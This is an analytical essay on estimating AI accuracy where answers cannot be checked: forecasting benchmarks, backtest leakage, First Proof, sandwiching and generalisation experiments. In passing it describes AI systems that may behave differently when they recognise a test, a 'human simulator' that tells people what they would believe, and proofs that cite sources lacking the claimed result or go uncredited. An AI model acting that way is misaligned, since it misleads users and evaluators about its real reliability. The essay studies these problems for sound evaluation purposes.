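The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

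She can change only the first term, and it is smallest when she reports *p*.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose three of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event 30% is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.21. Another forecaster, who gave 70% to four events, including the three that happened, and 10% to the other six, has an average score of 0.08.

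However, a low score means little without a comparison. If only 2% of the events on a list happen, someone who always answers 0% averages 0.02 without knowing anything about the events.

### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a user asks 100 questions of the form "Will this happen within ten years?" and 40 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the decade. A question resolves to yes as soon as its event happens, but it can't resolve to no until the deadline. After two years, eight questions have resolved, all to yes.

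| Forecast given to every question | Average score after two years (8 resolved) | Average score after ten years (100 resolved) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.33 |

The forecaster who expected nearly everything to happen looks almost perfect after two years but ranks last once all the questions have resolved. The outcomes are missing not at random, because whether a question has resolved yet depends on its answer.

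The user can avoid this by also asking how likely each event is within two years. After two years he can score all 100 of those forecasts, eight for events that happened and 92 for events that didn't. Someone who gave each event 8% would average 0.07, and someone who gave each 90% would average 0.75. But these scores would only cover two-year forecasts, and he may care about what happens in ten years.

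### Questions without a clear answer

Forecasters can score a question only if they can agree on how it turned out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The study's own questions didn't always pass, including one about whether countries would officially declare that they had nuclear weapons. India exploded a device in 1974 and tested several more in 1998, and people could dispute when it had made such a declaration.

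In an article on long-range forecasting, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. That forecast is easy to compare with population estimates, whereas a forecast that the world would become less stable is hard to check. The funder also warns that even a precise forecast can become hard to check, for example if an agency stops measuring the quantity reliably.

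Rewriting a vague question can turn it into a different one. The exporter may want to know whether a new partner will be trustworthy. He can ask whether the partner will pay the next three invoices on time, but the partner could do that and still sell the exporter's designs to a competitor.

Questions about the effects of decisions are especially hard to resolve. If a government requires masks, nobody observes how many people would have died without the requirement. Even a plain conditional question, such as whether the stock market will crash if the Democrats win an election, resolves only if they win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in an earlier test that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A good score on ordinary questions would therefore have been a poor guide to those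 systems' conditional forecasts. Experts interviewed for the post expected AI systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how they now compared with an average smart person.

### Backtests

Developers often want to know at once whether a new version of a model forecasts better, so they run backtests, in which they restrict a system to information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain how backtests can leak the answers.

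The choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer puts the question in a backtest in 2025 because its answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known, it must be no. A model given the test date can answer correctly without any medical knowledge. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

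Some developers write their questions after the events, using news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers that exploited such shortcuts correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the dataset containing this example.

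Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became widely known only during the pandemic. Even if every page is correctly dated, the order of the results can reflect what happened later. Some pages also change but keep their old date. One result dated January 2024 highlighted a Nobel Prize announced that October.

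A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff date. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They acknowledge that this might have been a guess, since by October people were already discussing a possible visit.

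Developers can reduce these leaks by using only questions that could have been settled either way by now, limiting searches to a frozen collection of documents, and testing models on events after their release. Small leaks are still difficult to rule out, and they matter when competitors' scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a backtest in which a system scored 0.108 against 0.111 for the median superforecaster (superforecasters are people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The system's developers reported leakage in 1.65% of search results. They also made forecasts on 64 live markets, but that was too few to distinguish the system's performance from the market consensus.

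### AI systems against human forecasters

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Its dataset questions come from records such as economic statistics and share prices. Its market questions come mainly from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus.

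In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, built by Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. A large p-value is only weak evidence that two forecasters are equally accurate, because it can also result from having too few questions to tell them apart.

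The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and none of their questions were given to the latest models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, which in effect means estimating how well the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. This is another inference from checked forecasts to unchecked ones. The institute says the estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

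Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, stresses this objection in *Not So Fast*. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the objection is sound. It also points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by April as more questions resolved.

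Another weakness of the market questions is that the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores and found that 442 forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested, although Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came close. The exporter's question about how a customer will react to a price rise has no market, so a score that depends on market prices is weak evidence about a system's answer to it.

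#### The Metaculus Cup

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5 an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions were all due to resolve by September and covered a wide range of events, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

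A single tournament can reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American politics that depend on an election with two equally likely winners. If 100 questions all depend on it, an honest forecaster gives each 50% and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who answers as if one candidate is certain to win scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. Her expected score is worse, at 0.5, but she has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. Because all 100 answers depend on one election, they provide little more evidence of skill than a single answer would.

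Three AI systems finishing in the top five is less likely to be luck, unless AI systems made up a large share of the entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says AI systems are now close to human performance. But it compares recent tournament results to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that people might come to trust AI because of its forecasting record, at a time when expert humans still forecast better. AI systems now have a strong record on questions about public events that resolve within months, but much of the advice people want from them concerns longer periods.

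### From months to decades

Forecasts of more distant events are usually less accurate, but accuracy can decline more slowly for skilled forecasters. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Tetlock and colleagues had data on much longer periods. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last forecasts could not be fully checked until 2022. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject, and compared everyone's forecasts with a simple rule that always predicts no change.

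| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Nuclear weapons: no change | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Someone who expected the five-year border scores to hold for 25 years would have underestimated the error by a factor of 2.5. Borders also changed more often over the longer period, so the rule of always predicting no change did worse too. The forecasters' error was about 60% of that rule's error at five years and 65% at 25, so their advantage over the rule shrank much less than their accuracy did.

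Experts on nuclear weapons kept their advantage over the other forecasters for all 25 years, which gives some support to using a shorter record. However, only three countries in the study changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so a few people who had followed those countries closely could account for much of the difference. Expertise made no significant difference to the border forecasts, however many years ahead they looked.

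The researchers had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a chance, and they say they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* attributes the good results to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters. Neither explanation would justify applying these scores to long-range forecasts in general.

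#### Nuclear war

The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Years ahead | Experts on nuclear weapons | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

The experts scored better over the first 25 years because there was no nuclear war. Their better record doesn't help anyone choose between the forecasts for 2047 or 2097, because the two groups nearly agree about those. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others, with 0.85 against 0.73. The ranking therefore depends on a single outcome, and someone who gave war a low probability could have been right or lucky.

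#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts questions about threats to humanity, reaching as far as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

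Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The question asked for the year this would happen, so if AI systems had not yet done it, the question would still be open and wouldn't yet have counted in the superforecasters' favour. The same forecasters overestimated green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

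The institute then tested whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was correlated with the risks they forecast for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These correlations compare accuracy with opinion, so they don't show whether good short-run forecasters will also be more accurate about 2100. But the better forecasters' risk estimates were, on average, no higher or lower than everyone else's, so identifying them does little to help a user judge how large the risks are. The study could also have missed a modest relationship, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of one person's skill. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

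### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions won't resolve in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. For these, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organiser can pay the prizes immediately, even if the question is how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

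The hope is that careful forecasters will expect the others to be careful too, so everyone does best by working out the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer about pandemic deaths. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers is stable if everyone gives it, because anyone who switches loses the prize.

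The argument rules out the lazy answers by assuming that at least one forecaster, Anna, always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know someone will. It also assumes that the prize is large enough to justify the effort, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves.

Private information causes a different problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language should ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it, even though it would improve her forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chances aren't independent if nobody on the team reads the language.

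A shared mistake is harder to prevent. If both groups put a risk at 2% when it is 10%, everyone predicts the other group perfectly and wins the prize. A forecaster who knows the risk is higher still has an incentive to report 2% if she expects the others to do so. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records are usually well calibrated, so other forecasters have little reason to expect them to be biased. But those records come from questions that resolved, so the method relies on accuracy carrying over to questions that don't.

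Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment. Forecasters scored on predicting one another's forecasts were as accurate as those scored against actual outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people as well as ordinary scoring does. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions with known answers, and careful people may find it easier to converge on the truth on those questions.

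In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. They converged on recommendations that the researchers still consider sound in hindsight. Nobody observed what would have happened under the policies not chosen, so this study supports the method less strongly than the experiment does. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range risks and for judging the quality of forecasters' explanations.

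How strong the agreement is as evidence depends on how the forecasters reached it. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's followers fail this condition, however many there are. Two panels of language models could also fail it if they shared a misconception.

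## Building checkable tasks as hard as the uncheckable ones

Forecasters can wait for events, but the pharmacist's patient needs an answer before anyone studies the two drugs. The pharmacist can instead test the model now on matched tasks, which are questions that resemble his own but have known answers. If they match his questions in everything that affects the model's accuracy, its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on questions he can't check.

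### What has to match

Suppose a laboratory has measured how 40 pairs of rarely used drugs interact but hasn't published the results. The pharmacist could build his test in four steps.

1. He lists the features that probably affect accuracy, such as how much people have written about each drug, whether anyone has written about the pair, how much reasoning the answer takes, and how he words the question.
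2. He chooses pairs from the laboratory's list that resemble the ones in his real questions in these respects.
3. He keeps the answers hidden from the model, which means using only unpublished results and a service that doesn't store his questions for training.
4. He mixes 40 matched questions with 40 real ones and asks a colleague to sort them into the two groups.

If the colleague sorts 62 of the 80 correctly, when guessing would give about 40, she has noticed a difference. It may be that the laboratory studied mostly heart drugs. If the type of drug could affect accuracy, the pharmacist should add it to his list and choose again. If she only noticed that the laboratory writes drug names in capitals, he can just retype them.

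If she sorts only 43 correctly, she may be guessing. But the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so she could be slightly better than chance at telling the questions apart, and a specialist might spot something she missed. He should also ask the model to sort the questions, because a model that recognises a test might answer more carefully, like the translator who prepared when he saw the clerk.

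Matching doesn't restore positivity, because the pharmacist's own questions still have no chance of being checked. He has to assume that the remaining differences between the two groups don't affect accuracy.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published a test of this kind, made up of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had already proved the answers but had never posted them online or presented them in talks, and they released the proofs about a week later. As Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof*, keeping the answers private until then made it harder for an AI system to succeed by finding or remembering an existing solution.

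The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models confidently offered proofs for all ten questions in the team's own tests, but only two were correct. Outsiders could also enter, and OpenAI used an unreleased model. It eventually claimed that at least six of the model's proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon identified possible gaps in one of them. Human experts had worked alongside the model, even though the rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from AI. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some entries were nearly impossible to vet, and it could be hard to tell how much the AI had done alone.

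The organisers therefore ran the next test themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. Three of the systems were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to divide up a problem, check the work and try again. At least two specialists refereed each proof without knowing which system had written it. Nature called the test the first to combine research-level problems, solutions absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

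A third batch followed in October. The best system in both June and October was ProofCouncil, an academic harness that uses models from several companies.

| Batch | Longest human proof allowed | Best result in the organisers' tests | OpenAI's public model on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| February (pilot) | About 5 pages | 2 of 10 | Not reported separately |
| June | 8 pages | 6 or 7 of 10 | 4 or 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) |
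| October | 12 pages | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The uncertain June figures come from Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, which explains that some proofs fell near the pass mark. First Proof (2026) later put the figures at seven and five. In October, a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none of the ten problems. All of its proofs contained major errors, and the run cost about $2,000. Astra solved seven in a run that cost $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888.

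The improvement is probably real, but ten problems can't measure it precisely. A system that solves 60% of such problems would get nine or more out of ten right about 5% of the time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

#### The penalty for a wrong proof

In June, each proof received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passing. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. A correct proof could not fail for bad writing or missing citations. One problem, contributed by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had already solved. Three systems passed by adapting his published proof,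 and two of them never cited it. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was right or nearly right, not that the ideas were new.

The referees also noticed that AI proofs tended to spell out routine steps in detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. A reader who checks only the steps she can easily follow would mostly be checking the sound parts.

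The October referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale for correctness as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. An incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system whose proof has a probability *q* of being right can expect

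*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

from submitting it. It should therefore submit only when *q* is above one half. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems. By the same scoring, two right proofs and eight wrong ones in the pilot would have earned −6, which is worse than submitting nothing.

A system that offers five right proofs and five blanks solves half the problems, as does one that offers five right proofs and five wrong ones. But someone who relies on the proofs can trust all of those from the first system and only half of those from the second.

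### The claim to sample real research

In the pilot, Abouzaid and colleagues said they had sampled their questions from "the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on". Their questions were much closer to that distribution than a benchmark of contest problems is, but they didn't draw them from it at random, and their selection rules favoured some kinds of question over others.

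Every contributor had to have solved the problem. This rule excludes questions on which mathematicians are stuck, and it can also exclude part of a question. One of the June problems concerned independent events that each happen with probability *p*. It asked for which *p* the weighted share of events that happen is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors had proved this for values of *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, so only a tiny part of the question had a known answer. They suspected that proving it up to 1/3 might be about as hard as a conjecture that had been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed by proving the inequality for other values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

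First Proof also required each proof to be short. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute this requirement in the pilot to the technical limitations of the AI systems, and say that most of the questions were lemmas (intermediate steps) from larger works whose main results were beyond those systems. The requirement would do little harm if researchers mostly worked on questions of that size. But suppose they are working on 1,000 questions, 200 of which have short proofs, and a system can solve 90% of those 200 and 20% of the rest. It would score about nine out of ten on a test like First Proof but solve only 34% of the 1,000.

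In the pilot, an AI system also had to be able to restate each question correctly from a one-page statement. Many research questions make sense only after pages of new definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues' test starts after someone has worked out what to ask, which they say is among the most important parts of research.

Another filter made the problems harder for AI. Before the June test, contributors tried their candidate problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped two problems because the models found existing results that quickly led to an answer. The models solved none of the final ten. A mathematician's everyday questions surely include some that an overlooked paper would settle, and AI systems are good at finding such papers.

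These filters push in different directions, and nobody knows their combined effect. I think the October scores are reasonable evidence about lemmas that a specialist expects to prove in a few pages, but weak evidence about questions she has failed to answer for years.

An organiser also can't match difficulty just by recording how long people took. The June contributors estimated these times in advance. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A problem about random processes had taken its contributors four or five weeks, but one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. The same mismatch between human and machine difficulty appeared in the medical exams.

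The sorting test would also be useful. Each contributor could supply one question she had solved and one she was still working on, and other specialists could try to tell which was which. If they usually could, the features they relied on would show where the solved questions were a poor match for the unsolved ones.

### One model on different sets of problems

GPT-6 Astra's results on two other sets show how much the choice of problems matters. In September 2026, it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark run by Epoch AI. In the same month, under a fixed budget set by Epoch, it solved 2 of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had yet solved.

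FrontierMath's problems take specialists hours or days, but each has a final answer that is an integer or a formula. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that a program can therefore grade the answers, and that this format also suits reward training. They add that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of its problems and solutions. Even without a leak, a final answer can be right when the reasoning behind it has a gap. First Proof's referees look for such gaps.

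An Erdős problem stays on the open list only while everyone who tries it fails. As AI systems improve, they remove the problems they can solve, so the remaining ones become harder on average. Some may be open mainly because few people have tried them, but problems that resist known methods are still overrepresented. The 3% success rate also depends on the budget. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes candidate results on nine Erdős problems from another AI project, some of them partial and five accepted only by AI reviewers. We can't compare these results with Epoch's figure without knowing how many problems that project tried.

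In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled open questions much more evenly. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics papers, used AI models to discard those that weren't really open, and kept 1,924. They then picked 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on all 200 conjectures, a stronger version on the ones left unresolved, and Astra Pro on whatever remained. Together the models produced 55 claimed proofs and 70 claimed counterexamples, which would settle about 62% of the 200 conjectures if all were correct.

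| Problems | What the set selects for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Hard problems with an answer a program can compare | Astra: 97.6% right |
| First Proof, October | Recently solved problems with short proofs | Astra: 7 of 10 right |
| Random conjectures | Questions that authors published without an answer | Three models: 62% claimed, none checked by experts |
| Open Erdős problems | Questions that have survived every attempt so far | Astra: 2 of 68 solved |

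The 62% counts every claimed solution, whether or not it was correct. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of the proposed solutions, but a model's approval of work like its own is weak evidence. Some of the counterexamples also relied on careless wording. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was probably meant to exclude. Jenne and colleagues did not try to have experts verify the solutions. They could have roughly estimated how many were correct by having specialists referee 20 of the 125, chosen at random.

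A mathematician deciding how far to trust Astra should therefore first ask which of these sets her question resembles. The first row may understate Astra's accuracy on a routine integral. If she has been stuck on a problem for two years, no row matches it well, though the last comes closest.

### Putting the model between novices and experts

Another design uses claims that some people can't check but others can. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", in which a model knows more than the people using it but experts can still judge the result. For example, non-experts use the model to answer medical questions without help from doctors, who then grade the answers. The non-experts are in the pharmacist's position, but the experimenter can use the grades to see whether their trust was justified.

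Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model told them, which would be a simpler explanation for at least some of the gain.

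Suppose there are 100 questions with four choices each. A participant knows 40 of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of the questions, whether or not he knows the answer.

| Who answers | Right on the 40 he knows | Right on the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, guessing when unsure | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| The model | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| The participant, copying the model when unsure | 40 | 42 | 82 |

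The participant and the model do better together than either does alone, although the participant never detects an error on a question he couldn't answer himself. On questions where he knows nothing, the pair would do no better than the model. So the 82% doesn't carry over to uncheckable questions, because the test didn't reproduce the user's ignorance, the one feature of those questions it was meant to match.

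Recchia and colleagues therefore used questions that they expected to be hard for non-specialists and that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. They told 192 people that the model was usually but not always correct, and let them question it. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In another study, people researched GPT-4's longer answers online, some with the model's guidance on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

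GPT-4 is now very old, so its error rate means little today. The participants' behaviour may be more lasting, and a more accurate model would give them better reason to defer to it. Recchia and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments made the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. This is an efficient way to study how people respond to arguments for both right and wrong answers, but people who believe a model is right 95% of the time will read its arguments differently. A good match therefore has to include both how often the source is right and how often its users believe it is right.

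### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Researchers can also treat easy questions as checkable and hard ones as uncheckable, while knowing the answers to both. In 2023, OpenAI researchers studied "weak-to-strong generalisation" by training strong models on weaker models' answers, including the wrong ones. The strong models were often more accurate than the weaker ones. Hase and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Both results suggested that people might be able to train models for work they couldn't grade.

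Later results are more mixed. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from their statements. The puzzles get harder with every extra person. They trained the model on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. In some runs the training feedback came from an answer key, and in others the model graded its own answers.

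This experiment can also show whether someone who could check only the smaller puzzles could have predicted accuracy on the larger ones. I calculated the predictions below myself, assuming, as in the Rasch model, that each extra person lowers the log-odds of a right answer by the same amount.

| Feedback on the training puzzles | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people, predicted from the other two | 6–8 people, actual |
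|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.0% | 31.0% | 8% | 10.3% |
| The model's own marks | 70.9% | 45.4% | 18% | 17.5% |
| Answer key | 78.4% | 52.6% | 20% | 21.4% |
| The model's own marks, then the answer key | 82.4% | 58.6% | 24% | 30.2% |

Training on small puzzles with the answer key doubled accuracy on the largest ones, but the model still got nearly four out of five of them wrong. Someone who checked only the smallest puzzles and expected the same accuracy throughout would have overestimated it by at least 50 points in every row. Following the trend across two levels would have reduced the error to at most about 6 points.

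The conditions here were ideal for finding a trend because every puzzle followed the same rules and the number of people gave an exact scale of difficulty. The pharmacist has no such scale for pairs of drugs, and no one has yet shown that years of human effort or length of proof can provide one for mathematics.

### When the missing answer is itself the difference

All these designs match the target question, which may have no known answer, to a task whose answer somebody knows. If that difference itself affects accuracy, matching on other features will not remove the effect, and nobody can measure it without the missing answers.

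The human simulator in the diamond vault gives whatever answer people would believe. A model like that would do well on the laboratory's 40 pairs if experts could have worked out those answers from general pharmacology, but badly on pairs where general pharmacology leads to the wrong answer. The colleague sorting the questions would see no difference between the two groups.

The best available reply is to grade the checkable questions by how hard it is to find the answer, and measure how accuracy changes with difficulty. Suppose the model is right on 88% of claims about drug pairs that the pharmacist can look up in a reference book, and on 80% of those that a specialist has to settle by comparing several papers. The same calculation as for the puzzles predicts 69% for pairs that only a laboratory can settle. The pharmacist writes down this prediction before he opens the laboratory's results,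 then finds that 71% are right. Extending the trend one more step gives about 59% for pairs that nobody has studied.

The successful prediction is some evidence against the model being accurate only when its user can catch its errors. Neither the pharmacist nor the specialist could check the laboratory's pairs, so such a model's accuracy should have dropped sharply at one of those earlier steps. But a model that gives the answer the best-informed expert would believe would also follow the trend for as long as experts can check the pairs, and its accuracy could drop suddenly after that. The pharmacist knows of reasons why accuracy might fall faster than the trend at the last step, but few why it might fall more slowly, so he should treat 59% as more likely to be too high than too low.
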